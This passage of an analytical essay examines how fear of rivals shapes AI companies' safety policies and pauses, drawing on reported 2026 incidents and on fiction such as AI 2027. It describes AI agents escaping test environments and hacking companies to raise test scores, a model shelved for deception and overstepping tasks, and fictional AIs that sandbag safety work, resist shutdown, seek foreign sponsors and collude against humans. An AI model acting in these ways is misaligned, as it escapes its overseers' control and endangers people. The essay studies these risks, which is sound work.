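Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was building what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and called this "a calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI was coming regardless, developers who cared about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others who cared less.

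In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the bet differently. He wanted Anthropic to set an example that other companies would feel pressure to follow, and denied that its strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then tended to become more interested in the practice. He conceded that this approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

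On this second account, careless rivals justify building dangerous AI only if Anthropic can make them more careful. But Amodei also called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise goes further than the support condition, under which a company would consider who would replace it before stopping. Nobody can test the promise while Amodei believes that safe AI is possible.

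### What the safety policies allow

The Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for its riskier models. In announcing a revision in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Critics objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025).

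This is amplification written into company policy, because OpenAI can accept more danger from its own product when a rival's is more dangerous. The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get weapon instructions from a competitor's model, a second model that gives the same instructions may do little extra harm. Misalignment is different, because each AI that might escape adds its own risk. If a rival's AI and OpenAI's each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent. OpenAI's promise to check the overall risk should therefore rule out most adjustments for misalignment, if the company measures that risk honestly.

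In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the framework to rate a new model in September.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to halting work on models that crossed certain risk thresholds without adequate safeguards. It weakened that promise in version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026. Anthropic now separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the second list. The reason it gave was almost entirely fear of replacement. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

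Anthropic replaced the old promise with what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy it had online in August 2026 still contained them. OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen strict rules if a rival is careless. Anthropic's commitments instead tighten looser rules if rivals are careful, which is the strategy of a player in a trust dilemma.

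City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. That is a fair account of what the company gave up, but Anthropic did not promise to continue developing such a model. In version 3.1 of the policy, in April, it clarified that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. The policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May, and Anthropic's published summary of the revisions lists no further change on this point.

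An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the policy had never bound the company as tightly as people thought. It had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, favoured honesty about such constraints over promises that Anthropic would not keep. It also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Each company could then point to the others as its reason for being less careful, as the two groups of farmers did with their leaders.

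### What the companies did after the break-ins

Real incidents tested these policies in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into other companies' systems to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, so the agents were misaligned in the sense used here, at least during the test.

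OpenAI responded by stopping much of its own work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. New monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

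OpenAI did not mention competitors in that statement. But Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He may have meant building defences against other companies' AI, keeping up with it, or both.

The caution did not last long enough to stop OpenAI from releasing its next product. Astra, a different model from the one that had hacked Hugging Face, was so good at hacking that OpenAI gave it the highest risk rating in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, explained that with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for it and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. An unusual ability to hack makes a misaligned model more dangerous,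 though it is not evidence that the model is misaligned.

Anthropic found that its own models had broken into outside systems too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their targets were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal tests, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins as well. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian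 Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's model had broken into three companies.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by at least six more weeks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described a delay to training, but Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to release. Amodei said that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. He was ready to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model.

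None of this suggests a company determined to keep its AI whatever the consequences, but the pauses were short. When discussing longer ones, the same people talked about competitors. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking Washington to help create a way to slow AI down internationally. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

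In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In a post of 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, but still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They acknowledged that OpenAI's pause had hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone could fall behind, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

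The support condition can explain why companies pause alone for weeks but ask others to join them before they will pause for years. Removing an untrustworthy AI sets a company back more when the pause is longer. Six weeks without a new model might reduce a leading company's chance of staying ahead by a few percentage points, while two years could reduce it to almost nothing. The break-ins may also have made a short pause less of a setback, because several competitors had to deal with the same problem at once.

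However, this is an inference, and the companies had other reasons to behave as they did. A company whose AI has just hacked five other companies can expect lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic's announcement came less than a month after midterm elections in which, as Johnson wrote, many voters turned against AI and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down would have been less of a sacrifice. A company near the front can also gain from a rule that slows everyone, because the rule would keep competitors from catching up.

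Even critics who think Amodei is too timid accept that a rival can be a reason to continue AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He and Amodei disagree about how much risk a country should run to stay ahead, and about whether it should pause before an agreement or only after one.

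### The model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the suspect AI of the earlier calculation. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that in alignment tests the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

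A company in a close race had evidence that its newest AI might be misaligned, and dropped the release. Fear of being replaced by a rival evidently did not determine its decision. The episode also counts against the cynical view that AI companies will release anything for fear of falling behind.

OpenAI's decision to drop the model is weaker evidence about what it would do if dropping one were expensive. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers did not have to go elsewhere, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). In the earlier calculation, a faction with a 40 percent chance of staying ahead with a replacement would accept up to a 51 percent risk from its suspect AI. If that chance were 95 percent, the limit would fall to about 4 percent. A deceptive model is also a bad product, so a company might withhold it for the same reason it would withhold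 one that kept crashing.

A company that shelves a release may also let its own staff keep using the model, perhaps to build its successor. Anthropic went further on this point in November, when it decided to limit its employees' use of a new model.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. This matters because the public has to trust the developer to report and act on its own bad test results, even when competitors may be about to overtake it.

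### "Woke AI" and the Pentagon

Political camps in the United States distrust AI developers for reasons that have little to do with misalignment. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump's main target was what the order calls the ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when asked for pictures of them.

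The order shows a fear that AI will carry the other side's values, but not that Trump's camp would put up with a dangerous AI to keep those values out. The closest thing to such a case came two weeks before the order, when Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials may have been forgiving because xAI shared their dislike of woke AI, but that is only a guess, since the Pentagon made similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that summer and Musk had recently fallen out with Trump.

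In early 2026 the Trump administration dropped Claude, an AI it had been relying on, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Anthropic sued after Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

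Removing Claude from the military caused little disruption because another American developer could do the job, as was also true of the White House's brief ban on two Anthropic models in June. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. There was still some disruption, and Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out.

### Rival money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group that wants light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger rules.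 Anthropic cited the large sums on the other side as one reason for the gift.

Neither group is tied to one party. Leading the Future set up separate organisations to support Democrats and Republicans, and Public First Action's first advertisements helped two Republicans. The contest is between people who want AI to move faster and people who want it to slow down, and both parties include some of each.

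A voter who wants strict rules might distrust Anthropic and still welcome its political spending, for fear that candidates funded by its opponents would otherwise win. That would be fear of replacement applied to a developer. Anthropic's explanation shows that it was responding to its opponents' spending, but the voter's reasoning is a guess. After the Democrats won their majority in Congress, politicians more likely concluded that many voters wanted neither camp's billionaires. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority.

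### Do voters punish their own side?

There is little evidence about whether ordinary Democrats and Republicans are loyal to particular AI systems, but political scientists have studied a similar loyalty to candidates. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked whether Americans would vote against a politician from their own party who behaved undemocratically. They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 people pairs of imaginary state legislature candidates and asked which one they would vote for. They randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, sex, race and profession.

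Some of the candidates also held an undemocratic position. For example, one wanted to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party, and another said a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Because Graham and Svolik assigned these positions at random, they could measure how many votes candidates lost for holding each one and compare that loss with the effect of party and policy.

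Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote on average. In contests that resembled real elections, in which the candidates' parties and policies lined up in the usual way, the loss fell to 3.5 percent, which would decide only a close race. Supporters of both parties punished undemocratic candidates from the other party more than those from their own, and the two groups were about equally lenient towards their own side. People with weaker party loyalties and more moderate views were more willing to switch their vote.

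Svolik explained results like these in *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019). He argued that most voters value democracy but also care about issues such as taxes, abortion or immigration. The further apart the parties are, the more voters give up if they punish their own side's candidate by electing the other side's. Ambitious politicians can exploit this by making voters choose between democracy and the policies they want. In terms of the support condition, polarization widens the value gap, which lets a politician undermine democracy further without losing support.

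The parallel is closest when a voter has only two candidates to choose from. Dropping their own candidate then means electing the rival, just as a faction that drops its AI without a replacement would give its rival the lead. In a party primary, a voter can reject a bad candidate without helping the other party, just as OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 and keep selling GPT-6. But the experiment used imaginary politicians, and the participants' choices had no consequences for them. Voters can also choose again at the next election, while an AI that has escaped may be impossible to remove.

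Later studies support the result but complicate the explanation. *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik and colleagues, 2023) reports similar experiments in seven European countries, where voters on the illiberal and far right were the most willing to forgive undemocratic behaviour. The equal leniency of the two American parties therefore does not hold everywhere. *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-group Threat* (Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay, 2022) reports that Americans were more willing to weaken democratic limits on power when their own party held it, especially if they saw the other party as a threat. Fear could explain this, but people who feel threatened may also differ from others in many other ways.

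Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested one version of the idea more directly in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* They changed how warmly people felt towards the other party and found no effect on their support for democratic norms, which suggests that dislike of opponents isn't what weakens that support. This only partly undermines Svolik's argument, which depends on how much voters think they would lose under the other party. A person can feel friendlier towards Republicans and still fear their tax policy. Similarly, an American might come to like the Chinese people and still fear a superintelligence run from Beijing.

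Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) raised a more serious challenge in *Rationalizing Democracy*. Graham and Svolik assume that voters recognise their candidate's undemocratic behaviour and choose to tolerate it. In experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, Krishnarajan found that people often avoid this choice by changing how they see the behaviour. They tended to regard breaking democratic rules as democratic if they liked the policy the politician was pursuing, and acting within the rules as undemocratic if they disliked it.

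If backers of AI think in the same way, the support condition overstates how carefully they weigh the risk of misalignment. It assumes that they first estimate that risk and then compare it with what they would lose by dropping the AI. Krishnarajan's results suggest that the prospect of losing could itself lower the estimate. An engineer who dreads being overtaken might see three dishonest answers in several hundred tests and conclude that the tests were faulty, without feeling that he had accepted a risk.

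## Could a misaligned AI profit from fears that already exist?

An engineer who fears being overtaken may talk himself out of a warning about the AI he is testing, which then stays in service without having to persuade him. More actively, a misaligned AI whose makers decided to drop it could offer itself to their enemies. The fullest accounts of both possibilities are in fiction, which can show how people might reason but not how likely they are to reason that way.

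### A vote in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine an American company, OpenBrain, whose newest AI, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress every week. The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind.

The narrator tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain's staff have only clues. Agent-4 seems to do worse than it could on safety research, and it seems to think about deception and takeover for no work-related reason. Each clue has a possible innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until it can run more tests, and have the previous model, Agent-3, design a successor that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that a pause would give China the lead and control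 over the future.

After a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, the White House sets up a committee of company managers and government officials to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that if the company keeps trusting Agent-4, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover.

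Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is still only two months behind. They think slowing down without losing the lead would require either sabotaging the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely to them. The chief executive, who is only pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4, so that work can go on at almost full speed.

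In the first of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick repairs, the warning signs disappear, and the managers readily believe they have dealt with the danger. By 2030, AI has killed nearly everyone.

Agent-4 takes no part in the committee's debate. The rival project is real, and the Americans feared it long before anyone suspected their own AI. A two-month lead affects how much evidence the committee wants before acting, though it has no bearing on whether Agent-4 is misaligned. Letting the lead affect that standard is reasonable up to a point under the support condition, but the researchers were asking for time to gather the evidence their opponents said was missing.

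The story also gives a reason to doubt that fear was the majority's only motive. A month after the vote, DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. If the Americans had been racing only because they feared losing, they could have stopped then. Instead, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

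### The other ending

In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so only two of its ten members need to have changed sides. Public anger and the members' own fears about Agent-4 influence the vote. OpenBrain first limits communication between the copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside specialists, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment. It switches Agent-4 off only after they find proof that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company.

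So the committee doesn't have to choose between trusting Agent-4 and permanently abandoning it because of a few clues. But the investigation slows OpenBrain's research. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, while its safer replacement speeds it up only 20 times, and DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain recovers because the president shuts down the five next-largest American projects and sells it most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

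China has only about a tenth of that computing power and no such reserve. Its leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own AI has the same problem, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They settle for a remedy they expect to be quick, and it fails. So the American decision to slow down doesn't free China from the same dilemma.

American diplomats later warn that China's next model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run a set of tests designed by the American AI, using their own older models. The tests wrongly clear DeepCent-2. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 might have interfered, but the two sides don't resolve the question. DeepCent-2 goes on to betray China in a secret deal with the American AI.

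Here the rivalry also protects a misaligned AI because the best evidence against it comes from people its backers have reason to distrust. A government would be foolish to scrap its best AI whenever an enemy called it dangerous, but also foolish to ignore the warning if only the enemy had the skill to detect the danger.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They added the second to show a more hopeful outcome, and they warn that it is not a recommendation. The two votes are therefore not evidence of how a real committee would decide. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on evidence that also fell short of proof, but it had much less to lose than OpenBrain.

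### An AI that looks for a sponsor

If an AI's backers drop it, someone else might back it. Lukas Gloor raised this possibility in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay about preventing suffering on a vast scale. One way a superintelligent AI might protect itself against people who could switch it off, he wrote, was to send its code to foreign governments, ideally ones with "little to lose and a lot to gain". The AI would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second copy and gave it control of their strategic resources.

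Gloor did not explain why a government would accept, but fear of a stronger country could be a reason. A country with no advanced AI has no lead to lose, and by the earlier calculation it might accept up to an 85 percent chance that the AI was misaligned.

The government should also think the risk is very high. An AI that has deserted its makers has shown it will act against the people it was supposed to serve, so its offer is itself a reason for distrust. The AI could answer that its makers were tyrants, and a government that already believed this might be convinced. But the government would still have no way to enforce the AI's promises. As Goldstein argues, an AI's abilities are also hard to measure, so the government might not know how powerful an AI it was letting in.

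The governments with the least to lose by backing a misaligned AI may also be the least able to help it. A leading model needs large data centres and a lot of electricity, which a small, poor country is unlikely to have. A middle power with some computing capacity and a strong grievance against the leading country would be a more useful sponsor, although it would have more to lose.

In *AI 2027*, American officials worry mainly that an escaped AI might join a foreign adversary for protection. A small group of them plans for an escape in August 2027, before anyone has evidence against Agent-4. They consider an escape unlikely and are not especially worried about what the AI could do alone. Nobody knows how to prevent it from joining an adversary, but the government and OpenBrain agree to build an emergency shutdown system for the data centres.

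The fear that an untrustworthy AI could escape to a rival gives its backers a good reason to secure it and shut it down early, before it can leave. But if they thought it could already escape, they might hesitate to act against it, because a failed attempt could hand the AI to the rival. Trying to remove it could then strengthen the rival as well as weaken the backers.

### Cortés and Tlaxcala

Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico to explain the officials' concern. Kokotajlo (2020) had already explored the comparison in a blog post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, about how small groups of Europeans conquered huge territories with weapons that were better than their enemies' but not overwhelmingly so.

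Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and absorbed it into his own. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlán, with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a native state hostile to the Aztecs, and organised a general uprising. When he returned for the final assault in May 1521, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies and about 1,000 Spaniards, who made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city.

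Tlaxcala was independent, though Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. The Aztecs had surrounded it, cut off much of its trade and fought it for decades, so it had reason to fear that they would conquer it, demand tribute and sacrifice its captured soldiers. It also had reason to distrust the Spaniards, whom it had fought in 1519 before making peace. In 1520 it could probably have killed the Spanish survivors who came to it for shelter, but it chose to help them.

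The alliance destroyed Tlaxcala's main enemy. Under Spanish rule, the Tlaxcalans received privileges that most native peoples did not, including a government of their own and relief from some taxes. But they lost the independence they had defended against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala had to give up its religion. Epidemics killed most of its people, though European diseases would probably have reached it whichever side it took.

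Siding with Cortés was a defensible choice for Tlaxcala's leaders. They came out of the war better than the Aztecs did, and they might have fared worse if they had refused him and he had found other allies. But they helped bring in a ruler they could not remove. A government could also have good reasons at the time for sheltering an AI, and end up with a ruler it could not remove.

Kokotajlo concludes from this and two similar cases that an AI might be able to take over without miraculous weapons if it were somewhat better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy. The war might look like one between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. By the time that group won, the advisers might be its real rulers, and they could use the people who obeyed them to suppress those who did not.

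Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the conquests prove nothing about AI. Critics, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, objected that he had neglected disease, which had thrown Mexico into chaos. He conceded that such conquests might need a time of disruption, but withdrew the concession after reading three long books. He also denied that he had picked unusual cases, pointing out that Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean had similar success within a few decades. But these men came from neighbouring countries in the same period, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so the three cases are not independent.

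The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. After the conquest, Spain could send more soldiers, settlers and officials, so Tlaxcala's allies grew stronger through reinforcements that Tlaxcala did not control. A runaway AI has no home country to reinforce it. At first it would need its sponsor's computers and electricity, and the sponsor could cut them off if it noticed a betrayal in time.

In other respects, an AI could be a more dangerous ally than Cortés. It might not need living subjects, as the Spaniards did. The Tlaxcalans had also met the Spaniards in battle and knew roughly what they could do. And copies of one AI could advise several opposing governments at once, whereas Cortés could fight on only one side at a time.

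### One AI, many sponsors

A scenario written in 2026 with the AI Futures Project develops this last possibility. It is also fiction, and it changes the story of *AI 2027* so that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it and Agent-4 resists being switched off.

The president has Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, test each other. The results are ambiguous, but experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The White House fears losing to China, but it also sees that neither country wins the race if a misaligned AI does. It orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The Chinese government also stops using the copy it stole. Both governments are able to do this because each has another AI that is nearly as good.

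Agent-4 has copies elsewhere by then, and it turns to governments that have no alternative. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It says they are right not to trust it completely, but that they should trust the United States even less. It adds that they could switch it off whenever they liked, but a country that refused its help would soon fall behind those that accepted.

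The appeal relies on a fear these leaders already have and on a real imbalance, since the United States in the story has more computing power for AI than the rest of the world combined. Agent-4 only has to seem less dangerous than a future under American control, or give leaders a way to avoid being left behind, and it can do either without convincing anyone that it is safe.

Washington threatens sanctions against any country that harbours Agent-4. As a counteroffer, it sets aside 15 percent of US computing power for AI to share among countries that accept inspections of their data centres, and gives them access to Elara-3. Its closest allies get votes on some of the most important decisions about AI. Many governments accept. More than a dozen, including those of Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse to depend on the United States and start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. As the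 danger of war increases, many of them put it in charge of aiming their missiles and drones.

The story ends with a bargain among the AIs in which Agent-4 and a misaligned Chinese AI get three quarters of outer space and leave the Earth to humans. The scenario's writer thought it about as plausible that the bargain would collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful version partly because it was easier to work out.

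Many of the story's details are arbitrary, but its account of who drops the AI and who takes it in makes good sense. The two countries with replacements give it up, and those without are the most tempted to take it in. The American counteroffer follows the same logic by giving weaker countries a replacement and making an American victory less frightening, though it doesn't win over countries that distrust the United States too much to depend on it.

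### Why a common threat gains from division

A minority of governments gave Agent-4 enough computers and weapons to become dangerous, so it did not have to win over most of them. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers a mathematical model of how a strong opponent gains when the people it threatens are divided. The opponent in the model is a human movement rather than a misaligned AI. This movement, led by AI companies and their supporters, wants AI to replace people's work, while a "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help people do their work.

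In the model, each movement consists of equal parts, which fight one at a time. A movement's total strength is fixed, so splitting it into more parts makes each part weaker. A part's chance of winning a battle depends on its strength relative to its opponent's. The winner of each battle pushes the front line one step into the other movement's territory, and the fighting continues until one movement has no territory left. The advantage of splitting is that each part holds one step of territory, so a movement with more parts can lose more battles before it is defeated.

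Let m be the number of parts in the pro-human movement, n the number in the other movement, and s the other movement's total strength relative to the pro-human one. The pro-human movement then wins the whole conflict with probability

(1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m + n)), where x = s × m / n

Here x is the odds against the pro-human movement in a single battle. If x is 1, the probability is m / (m + n). The table gives some results for an opponent with two parts.

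| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning if the opponent is half as strong | Chance of winning if the opponent is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 6% |

Against the weak opponent, splitting in two helps the movement slightly, because it can then survive an unlucky defeat. Against the strong opponent, the movement does best if it stays united, and each further division lowers its chance of winning. The model's main prediction, which Park and Tegmark prove, is that unity gives the best chance of winning against any sufficiently strong opponent, and that this chance falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

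People may still refuse to unite. In the model, each member must give something up now for the movement to unite, and any member can veto it. If a movement split in two faces the stronger opponent, uniting raises its chance of winning from 20 to 33 percent. A member will agree only if what it gives up is worth less to it than about 13 percent of the value it places on victory.

Park and Tegmark identify five kinds of members who would refuse. Some care little about the future, some underestimate the harm they would suffer, and some expect to benefit if the other side wins. Defeatists overestimate the opponent's strength and complacent members underestimate it, so both think their actions won't change the outcome and see no point in making sacrifices for unity. A government that took in a runaway AI would be of the third kind, because it would expect to benefit from the AI's success.

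Their historical examples include Napoleon's first Italian campaign, in which he had 38,000 men against 52,000 but kept the armies of Piedmont and Austria apart and beat them one after the other. They also quote AI executives whose statements could discourage resistance, for instance by calling AI's advance inevitable or its dangers remote, but acknowledge that these statements don't prove anyone meant to divide the public. All the examples illustrate the model rather than test it. A fair test would also have to look for divided alliances that won.

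The model leaves out the main obstacle to uniting against a misaligned AI, which is distrust between rivals. The members of its pro-human movement have no conflicts with one another and differ only in how much they would gain and give up. But the United States and China would each worry that the other might exploit its cooperation to take the lead. Either could refuse to cooperate even if it fully understood the danger and cared about the future. However, the veto may be too strict an assumption for governments, since an agreement between the two countries with the most powerful AIs could reduce the danger even if others stayed out.

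### Would it be a war between humans and AIs?

Barnett has a more basic objection to stories of this kind. In an online discussion, he argued that future wars are unlikely to set humans against AIs, and more likely to set AIs against other AIs, with people on both sides. The AIs would be additional parties with their own interests, and calling some of them "misaligned" would explain little. Nations also want different things, but usually live in peace because institutions restrain them, so he blamed wars mainly on the failure of such institutions.

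Barnett and the person he was debating discussed an imaginary AI that escapes from OpenAI and joins North Korea. Barnett said that if the AI really shared North Korea's aims, it would not be misaligned in any absolute sense, and that North Koreans could make the same complaint about an AI that served the United States. The other debater replied that OpenAI had not wanted its AI to defect, so the crisis would not have happened if the company had known how to align it.

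They partly disagree about what "misaligned" means. By the definition used here, the AI is misaligned, but the consequences depend on whether North Korea can control it afterwards. If North Korea can, Barnett is right that this is an ordinary conflict in which one country has acquired another's weapon. If not, North Korea may be fighting for an AI that will later discard it. The two cases could look the same for years, even to the North Korean government.

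Barnett's opponent also pointed out that the AIs that had not escaped might be misaligned too, and might not care much which side won. A balance of power between two AIs protects people only if the AIs remain opponents. This is a problem for a common objection to fears of a takeover, listed in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, that a balance of power would protect people if many companies and governments had AI.

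*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains why AIs with conflicting goals might still side with each other against humans. It gives the example of a tribal leader who tries to play off two hostile industrial nations that both want to colonise his tribe's land. But the nations know each other well and talk to each other far more often than to him. Each learns what he has offered the other, and they can gain more by dividing the land between them. They only need to be better at bargaining with each other than he is with either of them, even if they don't like or trust each other much.

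Very capable AIs might have a similar advantage over people. They could negotiate faster, and perhaps inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere. Both endings of *AI 2027* contain a deal between AIs. In the first, the misaligned American and Chinese AIs arrange what looks like a peace treaty between their countries. The treaty replaces both AIs with a new one that secretly serves its predecessors' goals, and people celebrate the end of the arms race.

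A reader of the essay replied that its history was wrong, because European powers fought each other constantly over their colonies and native peoples took different sides. The reader thought these choices mattered, and said that the Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The essay's author answered that few colonised peoples ended up better off, especially by playing both sides. Both can be right, because colonisers could be bitter enemies and still do little good for the people they colonised.

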